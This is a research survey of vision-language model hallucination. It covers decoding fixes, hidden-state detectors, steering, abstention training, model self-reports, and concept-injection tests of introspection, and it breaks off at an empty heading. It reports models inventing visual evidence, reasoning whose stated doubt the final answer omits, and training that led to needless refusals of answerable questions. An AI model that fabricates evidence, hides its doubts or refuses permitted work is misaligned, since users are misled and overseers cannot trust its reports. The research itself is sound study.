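Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE. Yin, Si and Wang traced such gains to other causes in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025). The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two versions of POPE, in which "yes" is the right answer to half the questions.

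| Source of the answer | Accuracy, MSCOCO random | "Yes" | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy picture | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The noise made LLaVA answer "no" more often, rather than affirm more absent objects as expected. Subtracting this tendency pushed the final answers towards "yes", which helped on the MSCOCO questions, where LLaVA had said "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it had said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the MSCOCO questions to 87.6%. Switching the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised it to 89.6%, more than contrastive decoding did.

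When a picture is too noisy to show the object, "no" is also a sensible answer, so contrastive decoding subtracts a reasonable response.

Some of the reported gains from contrastive decoding came from a safeguard that discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In one example, LLaVA gave "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would sometimes produce the wrong "yes", but the safeguard removes it because 8.8% is below the cut-off of 9.12%. On GQA questions, the safeguard alone produced between about half and nine tenths of the improvement over ordinary sampling. In captions, where a lean towards "yes" does not help, contrastive decoding raised the share with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

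*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to penalise individual words. The researchers measured how much a word's log-probability fell when they set the visual features to zero. A small drop suggests that the word came from the text rather than the image. This measure detected hallucinated words in the captions of 50 photographs with an AUROC of only 58.8%. The researchers report that it beat entropy, at 38.0%, but reversing the direction of the entropy score would give 62.0%, which is higher than their measure's result.

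Their method did very well on one test of 96 questions graded by a single AI judge, but on POPE's adversarial questions it was a point less accurate than LLaVA's ordinary beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once. Both methods compare two runs from outside the model, so neither method needs a single run to contain any record of missing evidence.

### Detecting an object before the model names it

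Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) used hidden states in *TruthPrInt*. They asked models to describe photographs, then labelled each object mentioned as real or hallucinated, depending on whether it appeared in a reference description. They trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the layer-16 hidden state just before the object's name. For MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, they had 2,716 examples of each label.

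The detector was mediocre overall, with an error rate above 20% on a test set in which half the examples were hallucinations. It did better at finding a few clear cases. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of real objects, it flagged nearly 20% of hallucinated ones. About 10% of the objects in MiniGPT-4's captions were hallucinated, so among 1,000 mentions the detector would flag about 20 of 100 hallucinations and 9 of 900 real objects. Roughly two in three flags would be correct.

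Duan and colleagues call what the detector learns a "truthful direction". TruthPrInt doesn't add this direction to the hidden states, as a steering method would. It uses the detector to reject words and rewrite the sentence:

1. The model writes a sentence while the detector checks the state before each object.
2. If the detector flags an object, the procedure returns to the point in the sentence where the model's top choice had the lowest probability.
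3. It substitutes the next most likely word and lets the model continue from there.
4. If five attempts don't clear the sentence, the procedure takes the version with the fewest flagged objects and tries the model's second choice for each flagged word.

In one example, the detector flags "cup", and the procedure goes back and replaces "including" with "such". The model then continues the sentence differently and may not mention a cup.

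The researchers chose the least certain word because they believed such words often precede hallucinations, but they measured lower confidence before real objects. In MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence earlier in the sentence averaged 0.31 before real objects and 0.39 before hallucinated ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Rewriting may still help, but low confidence earlier in the sentence doesn't explain why.

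### Transfer, and fewer objects

The detector also worked on models it was not trained on. Duan and colleagues found the 64 directions along which each model's hidden states varied most, then aligned one model's directions with the other's. This alignment needs no hallucination labels from the new model. The table shows results on MSCOCO photographs for a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 with a different collection of images.

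| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5% → 16.9% | 11.7% → 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% → 10.3% | 6.1% → 3.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6% → 11.1% | 8.6% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.0% → 6.2% | 4.9% → 3.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 13.2% → 3.2% | 4.8% → 3.0% |

The most dramatic result, for InternVL, probably comes largely from its captions mentioning fewer objects. The first percentage divided by the second equals the average number of objects per caption divided by the average number of hallucinations per affected caption. For InternVL, this ratio fell from 2.75 to 1.07. Unless the captions that still contain hallucinations now contain many more of them, the new captions must mention fewer than half as many objects as before. For MiniGPT-4, the ratio fell only from 2.5 to 2.2, which fits the reported finding that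 its captions mentioned nearly as many objects as before.

The detector's information still seems to matter. When Duan and colleagues used a detector at layer 12 of MiniGPT-4, 24.2% of captions contained a hallucination, compared with 10.0–15.4% for layers 14 to 20. The rewriting procedure was the same, so rewriting alone can't explain the better results. However, detectors at different layers may flag different numbers of objects. A control that rejected the same number of objects, either at random or starting from the end of the caption, would separate these explanations. The position control is particularly important because word position could also explain why the detector transfers between models.

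Even if the detector uses information about the picture, the model may not have held that information in a form it could use. An experienced examiner can often tell from the start of an answer that a student is about to make a mistake, although the student has no idea. Similarly, the state before "bench" might encode a skate park, a vague shape and a sentence that lists surroundings. The detector learns from thousands of labelled examples that this combination often leads to an error, but the model may encode all of this without having connected it to the absence of a bench.

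The method made little difference on direct questions. On the original POPE, it raised MiniGPT-4's precision only from 60.7% to 61.0%. This is unsurprising, since the detector learned from states just before an object's name in a caption, whereas a POPE question already contains the name. But if the model had a general record that an object was absent, that record should be useful for both captioning and answering questions.

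### Steering towards the picture

VISTA, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, introduced, changes the hidden states directly. It runs the prompt with and without the image and takes the difference at the last token of the prompt, separately for each layer l:

v_l = h_l(with image) − h_l(without image)

While the model generates text, VISTA adds a multiple of this vector to each new hidden state and rescales the result to the hidden state's original length. It also mixes in word predictions from the five layers before the last, because words for objects and their properties tend to rank higher there.

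VISTA lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a hallucination from 46.4% to 20.4%, while contrastive decoding raised it slightly to 47.4%. VISTA also lowered the share for Shikra, another open model, from 56.8% to 31.4%. On POPE, where the researchers reduced the steering strength from 0.17 to 0.01, LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 86.2%. Steering too strongly made captions worse overall.

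The caption results suggest that the image's contribution at the end of the prompt remains useful throughout the description. But the vector contains everything that the image changed, including the scene, the colours and the presence of a picture. It could make "stove" and "sink" more likely than "refrigerator" even if the model doesn't represent the refrigerator's absence. Jiang and colleagues' removal of object directions has a similar limitation, because a word can be suppressed without the model representing that its object is missing.

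VISTA also can't help when the upload fails. The two runs are then identical, so the steering vector is zero.

### Two failed attempts at preference training

Hong and Quan tried to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop inventing answers about black pictures. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

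In one attempt, Hong and Quan trained the model to prefer its reply to the original photograph over its reply to a black picture, using 3,087 such pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the rate of invented answers about black pictures rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They conclude that the model memorised the preferred style of answer without learning to use the picture.

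The choice of training pairs may be a more direct cause. Hong and Quan selected cases of visual sycophancy using the rule they later corrected, which also counted many honest refusals as sycophancy. On their evaluation questions, this rule matched 72.4% of the model's replies, including refusals that made up 46.9% of all replies. If the training questions were similar, nearly two thirds of the rejected replies were refusals, so the training would have penalised the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

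Meanwhile, the average score on Latent Anomaly Detection rose from 3.85 to 9.04. The black picture now increased the relative probability of an admission far more than before, yet the model almost never made one. The score measures only the increase, so it can be high even when an admission remains unlikely.

The other attempt trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over its original hallucinated answers. Overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points to 61.4%. Accuracy rose by 24 points on questions that combined the picture with general knowledge, but fell from 85.4% to 46.3% on yes/no questions about objects.

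Hong and Quan attribute the collapse to the model learning that "no" is the safer answer. But with unrelated photographs, the model asserted objects from the question in 49.2% of cases, up from 15.1%, and a general lean towards "no" wouldn't produce that increase. The failures are therefore poor evidence about whether the model had a usable record of the black picture. They mainly show that rewarding better-looking answers doesn't ensure that the model checks them against the picture.

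### Making the decision explicit

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) had more success with questions that a normal photograph doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. The researchers built a set of 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, and removed those whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Probes given only the question or only the photograph then did no better than guessing, so a model has to relate the two to tell whether a question is answerable.

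When asked the questions directly, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the models were asked instead whether each question was answerable, these figures rose to 78.0% and 94.9%. But the share of answerable questions they accepted fell from 100% to 77.2% for the open models and from 98.0% to 68.4% for the closed models.

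The researchers then asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether questions were answerable, and took the difference between its average hidden states at the end of the prompt for answerable and unanswerable questions. This direction also separated the two kinds of question when the model was simply asked to answer, with an AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 92.0% in the judging task. Information about insufficient evidence was therefore decodable before the model began its reply, even though it usually went on to answer the unanswerable questions.

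He and Chen first trained the model to make its hidden states in the answering task resemble those in the judging task along this direction. This barely changed the model's behaviour, because the states in the two tasks already separated the questions almost equally well.

The successful method, Rep2Act, makes the model choose a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it gives its reasons and reply. One part of the training predicts the label from the hidden states, another widens the gap between the two tokens' scores, and a third makes the reply consistent with the chosen token. On the 300 test questions, the 3-billion-parameter model went from correctly deciding whether to answer 56.7% of the time to 86.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 59.3% to 88.7%. The smaller model refused at most about 27% of the answerable questions, even if all its remaining errors were needless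 refusals.

Rep2Act gives the best evidence among these interventions that a signal existed before training but had little effect on the answer. However, training on labelled examples may also have improved the signal by teaching the model to recognise gaps in the evidence that it had missed before. If the scores for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% allows an accuracy of at most about 82%, which is less than Rep2Act achieved.

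### Training on the wrong picture

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains why ordinary training gives a model little reason to check whether it has the right image. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, the most that a model can lower its average training loss by using the image is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose 95% of kitchen photographs show a refrigerator. The uncertainty about the answer is then only 0.29 bits, so a model that always relies on the prior loses at most that much per question. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. The paper proposes that the model responds as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. That would explain mirages, but it is an assumption about the model's behaviour, and the experiments don't test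 it by examining the model's internal states.

The paper's method, TIDE, first trains the component between the vision encoder and the language model to distinguish a question's correct image from wrong ones. The second stage pairs each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model has to answer when given the correct image and decline in the other three cases. This stage trains only small sets of weights added to the language model.

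The researchers trained ten models, some with several random seeds, for 15 runs in total. The models produced mirages for 45.0–88.2% of the black and wrong images before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. On MMStar, a benchmark not included in the training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original model's. Training on general examples of refusal did not have this effect, so the models needed examples that tied refusal to the image.

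The training also made the model refuse questions needlessly. Across four runs with the same method and model, it declined to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions that came with the correct image, so a developer could not rely on getting the lower figure.

TIDE may have worked because the original models already registered the mismatch and the training connected that signal to a refusal. Alternatively, the training may have taught the language model to make a comparison it had not made before. To test this, researchers could train a probe for mismatched images on the original model and look for the same signal after TIDE. If the signal was equally clear before training, and removing it from the trained model stopped the refusals, that would favour the first explanation.

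A model that declines to answer when the image is black or mismatched may behave differently when it receives no image. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, includes a run without images. Qwen3-VL-32B, which nearly always acknowledged Hong and Quan's black pictures, refused no questions in that run. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. TIDE's examples always included an image, even if it was black or the wrong one, so its results don't show whether such training would make a model decline when it receives no image.

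## What models say when asked what they could and could not see

People who can't access a model's hidden states have to rely on its self-reports. They can ask it whether an image has enough information to answer a question, which input its answer came from, or which kinds of visual task it is bad at.

A model needs different knowledge to answer each of these questions. It can judge whether a photograph shows enough of a kitchen to rule out a refrigerator by examining the photograph again, as it does when asked to check an object in its own caption. To say where an answer came from, it needs to know about its own processing. Its weaknesses are facts about its own abilities, but it could name many of them from general knowledge. For example, a model whose training text includes research on VLMs could report that it miscounts objects because VLMs in general do, and it would often be right.

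A correct report is therefore evidence of access to the model's own state only if it depends on something about this model or this run that the model could not infer from the question's wording or general knowledge.

### Videos with the outcome removed

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested whether models recognise when a question can't be answered from a video. They generated 1,404 pairs of test items from simulated physics scenes, with one answerable and one unanswerable item in each pair. In 202 pairs, the unanswerable item's video hides the outcome behind an opaque wall. In 500, it stops before the outcome of a process too sensitive to predict, such as dice tumbling down steps. The remaining 702 keep the complete video and change the question, for example to "What is the weight of the red color?"

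Their score rewards models that decline only when they should:

PECS = A × max(0, R − F)

A is the share of answerable items that the model gets right, R is the share of unanswerable items it declines, and F is the share of answerable items it declines. A model that always or never declines scores zero. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292.

The standard instructions described the model as part of a robot and asked for a final answer. A second version also told the model to respond "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the model declined to answer under each version, with the standard instructions first.

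| Model | Outcome hidden | Outcome visible | Video cut short | Complete video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8 → 84.3 | 3.0 → 6.6 | 16.9 → 91.9 | 0.2 → 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1.3 → 74.4 | 0.7 → 2.0 | 6.4 → 43.3 | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7 → 58.4 | 4.3 → 35.8 | 56.3 → 89.0 | 1.0 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.9 → 10.9 | 2.0 → 3.0 | 0.2 → 7.8 | 0.0 → 0.6 |

Both videos in each pair come with the same question, so the question's wording can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro declined many more of the unanswerable ones. Its reports depended on what the videos showed, and its low rates of declining under the standard instructions mostly reflect how it responded to those instructions. Gemma's improvement was less selective, since permission to decline also made it decline over a third of the scenes with a visible outcome. Qwen3-VL-8B hardly used the permission, much as most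 models ignored an "unknown" option for degraded photographs.

The wording of a question did help the model decline when the question itself was at fault. In the study's original evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer for 6.5% of the videos that were cut short, but declined 54.6% of the impossible questions about complete videos. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without watching the video. The gap was much smaller for the wall scenes (11.0% and 17.0%), where the altered questions asked about details that the video couldn't show, which is harder to tell from the text.

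The grading makes some of these figures less precise. The judges were three language models that saw only text, and they were told to count "neither" as declining to answer a two-way question. In one example, the question offered two bins and "somewhere else" as places a ball might go. Qwen3-VL Instruct replied that the ball would not enter either bin, which is a definite prediction, but the paper presents it as correct hesitation.

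When models did answer unanswerable questions, they nearly always made up evidence. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such replies from each of six models, and 87–99% described something the video didn't show. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in 17–24% of these cases they expressed doubt in the reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate of doubt, yet it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions than the version without such reasoning.

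### From the probe to "I don't know"

Pramono and colleagues argue that the models encode the lack of evidence but do not express it. Within each set, their linear probes perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable items, even in the first layer. This shows only that the inputs differ, so the researchers trained probes on one set and tested them on another.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on the wall scenes reached an AUROC of 75.7% on the videos that were cut short, and a probe trained on the shortened videos reached 88.2% on the wall scenes. The figures were almost the same (75.6% and 86.6%) when the unanswerable videos included only those the model had answered anyway. Under the standard instructions, the model declined to answer for only 10.9% of the hidden outcomes and 0.2% of the shortened videos.

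The gap is large, but the probes may not be detecting insufficient evidence. A wall and an early ending both remove the final event from view, and a probe could be detecting only that, whatever the question was. Asking about the colour of a ball that stays in view would test this, because the video would then show the answer despite the wall. The AUROCs are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of 37 layers for each test.

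To test whether this information can affect the answer, they took the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable items in one set, then added it at layer 20 while Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions from another set. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", this raised the share of answerable items it declined from 11% to 54%. Without permission, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. Subtracting the difference made the model decline fewer unanswerable items, with or without permission.

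Pramono and colleagues conclude that the permission lets an existing signal affect the output. Not all VLMs need it, since the same intervention worked with or without permission in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The baselines are puzzling. Without any intervention, Qwen declined 76% of the 50 shortened videos in this experiment but 7.8% of the 500 in the main test, although it had permission both times.

Changing an internal state changed the report while the wording stayed fixed, which is close to what reportability requires. The added direction might simply make "I don't know" more likely, as the researchers acknowledge, but a general effect of that kind doesn't fit all the results. The direction from impossible questions about the dice and similar scenes made the model decline to answer for 96% of the complete videos of those scenes but only 4% of the answerable wall scenes. The direction from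 the wall scenes produced rates of 90% and 46%. The information in each direction therefore seems to depend partly on why the evidence is insufficient.

### Predicting what a missing input would change

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, checked models' claims about their evidence by supplying what was missing. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on four tasks, each with two inputs:

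- mm-IMDb: name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster;
- parity: decide whether a function is even, odd or neither from its formula and its graph;
- max-flow: calculate the greatest possible flow through a network from a table of capacities and a drawing;
- GoldenView: answer a question about a driving scene from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

A model received one of two inputs. In a single reply, it gave its answer, predicted its answer with both inputs, and labeled the input it had "sufficient" or "insufficient". The researchers then ran the model with both inputs. The predicted change is how often the model's first answer differed from its prediction, and the actual change is how often it differed from the answer with both inputs.

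The table gives medians, in percent, over 20 combinations of model and supplied input. Precision is the share of "insufficient" claims that proved right because the answer changed. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the model had claimed the input was insufficient.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | "Insufficient" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mm-IMDb | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
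| Parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Max-flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GoldenView | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

Answers changed more than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations across the four tasks, and did not change at all in the other two. Javadov and colleagues conclude that models accurately recognise when their input is insufficient but rarely report it.

The precision on mm-IMDb is less impressive than it looks, because if 70% of answers change anyway, claims made at random will be right 70% of the time. The eight open models typically beat random claims by only 6.4 percentage points. Much of the change may also be instability that no model could be expected to predict. Any added or dropped genre counted as a change, and merely asking for the self-report altered the genre list for about 60% of the single inputs. Restoring the missing input with the simpler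 prompt held fixed changed about as many answers (60.6%).

Precision on GoldenView is far above the rate of actual change, so these claims are informative. But the prompt names the missing cameras, and a forward-facing camera holds the decisive view in 48 of the 52 questions that have one. With only general knowledge of driving, a model could do well by claiming that its input is insufficient whenever the front camera is missing.

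On max-flow, general knowledge misleads models. The table and the drawing contain the same information, so "sufficient" correctly describes the problem, but it can be wrong for a model that cannot read one of them. Gemma 4 E2B solved 71.9% of the problems from the table but only 21.9% from the drawing. Predictions that reflected this gap would have shown the table changing many answers, but the median predicted change was zero.

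The wording of the request also influenced the reports. The original prompt said that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two of the larger open models raised the median predicted change on mm-IMDb from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual 68.8%, but left the medians on the other three tasks unchanged.

The self-report prompts always specified which input was missing, so the results measure whether a model can judge the importance of a missing image, not whether it would notice a failed upload.

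### Which input the answer came from

Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. They compared these claims with the answers the models gave when shown only one input. The table shows the results for mm-IMDb, pooled over the ten models.

| Input that gives the same answer on its own | Models' claims | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
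| Plot summary only | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Poster only | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models overstated the plot's influence and understated the poster's, as one would expect if they relied on the common-sense idea that the plot determines a film's genre. The instability of the genre lists also affected the figures, because it makes a single input less likely to reproduce an answer exactly.

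The driving questions are more revealing because human annotators marked the view that supports each answer. The models' claims matched these annotations more often than their behaviour did. When a model's claims singled out one set of cameras, that set included the marked view in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when its behaviour singled out one set.

That makes the explanations useful for finding evidence, but it is not evidence that the model has insight into how it produced its answer. Given six pictures, a model can name the one that shows the pedestrian even if its answer would have been the same without that picture. An observer who had never seen the model's answer could give the same explanation.

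### Which visual tasks a model is bad at

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, separated self-knowledge from general knowledge more carefully. They tested 27 open and six proprietary models on 12,855 questions covering 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth. Before the test, they showed each model a description of one kind of task and two example questions with images, then asked how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly. Most of the results concern 26 open models and 11 kinds of task.

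On average, the open models predicted 84% accuracy and achieved 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy by 18 and 12 percentage points. Between two tasks, a model's predictions identified the one it did worse on only 52% of the time, close to chance. The average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for all of them.

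A model could therefore appear to know itself well just by knowing what VLMs find difficult. To remove this shared part, Kim and Moon fitted two straight lines for each model across the kinds of task k:

accuracy_k = a + b · R_k + e_k

prediction_k = a′ + b′ · R_k + d_k

R_k is the other models' average accuracy. A positive e_k means the model does better on the task than expected from R_k, and a positive d_k means it predicts a better result than expected from R_k. The correlation between e_k and d_k measures how well the model knows its own particular strengths and weaknesses.

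GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, was 8 points better than expected at finding small details in large images, but its prediction was 4 points below its line. For visual mathematics, its accuracy was 5 points below its line and its prediction was 6 points below. Over all 11 tasks, the correlation was +0.33.

The average over the 26 open models was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, which can't contain knowledge of the model in question, and the score was −0.01. The difference suggests at most a little self-knowledge, and its interval also just includes zero.

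The models didn't make full use of their general knowledge. They identified which of two tasks they were worse at in 52% of pairs when asked about themselves, and in 59% when asked about "a typical vision-language model". Some self-reports seem to repeat ideas about language models that are wrong in their case. Three Mistral models predicted that they would score 0% on many tasks, often adding that they could not process images, although the prompts contained images.

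Predictions about degraded images were no better. Most models overestimated how much blur or a covered image would reduce their accuracy, while 22 of the 27 open models predicted that they would count 21–50 objects about as well as one to three. In every condition, the other models' average loss of accuracy predicted nearly every open model's loss better than that model's own prediction did.

Training didn't teach the models much about their particular weaknesses. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own past accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but when comparing two new kinds of task, they correctly picked the one they did better on in only 48–68% of pairs. GLM-4.6V-Flash's correlation rose from −0.01 to +0.36 after training on its own accuracy, but it rose to +0.40 after training on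 the accuracy of a Gemma model with largely opposite strengths, so the increase may not reflect self-knowledge.

The models' answers did contain information about their particular weaknesses. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own replies. These averages correlated at +0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The correlation was −0.01 when another model's probabilities for the same questions were used, so the information did not come from the questions alone.

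A prediction made before seeing the questions is based on less information than probabilities from actual answers. The confidence that a model states immediately after answering is a fairer comparison, and it scored only +0.13. For images at reduced resolution, the probabilities correlated with a model's own loss of accuracy at +0.23. The correlation for its stated predictions was +0.13, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.32. An outside observer can therefore use answer probabilities to learn something about when a particular model loses visual detail, but the model's own statements give little reliable sign of it.

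## Whether models can tell what they saw from what was put in their activations

A person who remembers a refrigerator in a friend's kitchen may have seen it or only assumed it was there. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what we perceived from what our own minds generated. It is one form of source monitoring, the ability to work out where information came from. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (2023) summarises a theory that memories have no label for their source, so people infer it from cues. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them.

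*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains that people can confuse what they imagine with what they see because the brain reuses its perceptual systems for imagination. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) had people imagine a striped pattern while looking at visual noise. On the last trial, a faint real pattern appeared without warning. Of the people imagining the same pattern, 41% judged it to be real, compared with 25% of those imagining stripes at a right angle to it. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals add together, and that people judge the result to be real if it is strong enough.

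Similarly, the concept of a refrigerator can be active in a VLM's hidden states because the photograph shows one or because the language prior makes one likely. If nothing in those states distinguishes the two cases, the model has no internal basis for reporting that it did not see a refrigerator.

### Image or caption

In an easier version of the problem, both pieces of information are real inputs. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 VLMs a photograph with an unrelated caption and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They scored the answers that clearly came from one of the two:

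selectivity = share from the requested source − share from the other source

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to the maximum of 1. Many smaller models were unreliable, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero.

Some models place special marker tokens around the image. Hua and colleagues removed or swapped the image and caption markers in three of the best models. Both changes lowered selectivity, but swapping did not reverse the answers. The models still reported the image's content accurately, while their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Image tokens differ so much from text tokens that a linear probe separated them perfectly even before the language model's first layer.

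These models therefore recognise image content largely by its form and less by the label attached to it. That works well for ordinary inputs, but it suggests that a model could treat anything with the right form at the image's positions as something it saw.

### Planting a known concept

When a model answers a plain question about what it saw, nobody knows exactly what its hidden states contained. In concept injection, the experimenter avoids this problem by adding a known concept to the hidden states and checking the model's report against it.

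Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this technique on Anthropic's Claude models with text alone. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The models could often copy out a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected into the activations for that sentence. Lindsey describes the models' introspective ability as highly unreliable.

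Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, extended the method to six VLMs. They changed a hidden state h by

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

Here v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the hidden state. To plant a "thought", they added this vector at the tokens that open the model's reply and at every token the model then wrote, so it was absent while the model processed the picture and the question.

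The model had to name the main object it saw, answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether there was an injected thought, and name that thought. In one trial, Gemma-3-27B received a picture of a laptop and an injection of "airplane", and correctly reported the laptop as the object and "airplane" as the thought. A report counted as correct only if the model said "yes", named the concept as the thought and did not also name it as the visible object.

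### One model out of six

With a plain grey picture, Gemma-3-27B gave a correct report in 34.7% of 150 trials. Without an injection, it falsely reported an injection in three of 972 trials (0.3%). Random vectors of the same relative length never led it to report an injection. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the rate of correct reports was almost as high on the other 100 (33.0%).

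An injection might also make the model say the word without recognizing that anything is unusual. As a control, the researchers used the same injection but asked only for the visible object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the exact concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. If loosely related words also count, such as "loyalty" for a dog, the rates are 15.3% and 34.7%, so asking about injected thoughts still more than doubles the rate.

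The table gives percentages for the grey picture, with exact matching in the second and third columns.

| Model | Reports an injection | Correct report | Names concept in control | Reports concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
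| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 |

None of the other models showed an ability to identify injected concepts beyond the control. Qwen3-VL-8B reported injections more often than Gemma but could rarely name the concept. LLaVA could not follow the control prompt. It also reported random vectors as injections in 21.3% of trials, which makes many of its "yes" answers weak evidence that it detected the concept.

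### Thoughts reported as sights

Even Gemma often attributed the concept to the wrong source. The picture was plain grey, but Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 22.7% of trials at α = 0.2 and 51% at α = 0.4. It never did so at α = 0.1. This resembles Dijkstra and Fleming's finding that people take a strong enough signal to be real. The resemblance is loose, because strengths of 0.4 and above can also stop the model from following the answer format.

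Showing an object unrelated to the injected concept had an even larger effect, lowering correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. Gemma usually named the visible object correctly, but it reported an injection in only 15.3% of trials, down from 44.7%. Photographs similarly lowered correct reports, from 41.7% to 1.9%.

By the looser measure, LLaVA's correct reports instead rose from 6.7% with a grey picture to 16.0% when an object was visible. With the grey picture, LLaVA named the injected concept as the visible object in almost half the trials, which counts as a failure. When the picture showed a real object, LLaVA may have named that as the visible object and so reported the concept as the injected one.

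Models also made the opposite error, reporting an injected thought when nothing had been injected. With a reworded prompt, Gemma did this for 93% of pictures of objects. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. InternVL3.5-8B made the same kind of error with the standard prompt.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on Gemma's reports of the same injection:

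| Prompt | Correct report | Concept reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Without the statement that thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
| Asks about the injection before the visible object | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Introduction adapted from Lindsey's | 0.0% | 52.0% |

With each of the first three prompts, Gemma never reported an injection in the 62 trials that had none. The 34.7% comes from the most favourable prompt, and gives little idea of how well the model would tell the sources apart if nobody told it they were separate.

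### Content planted in the picture's tokens

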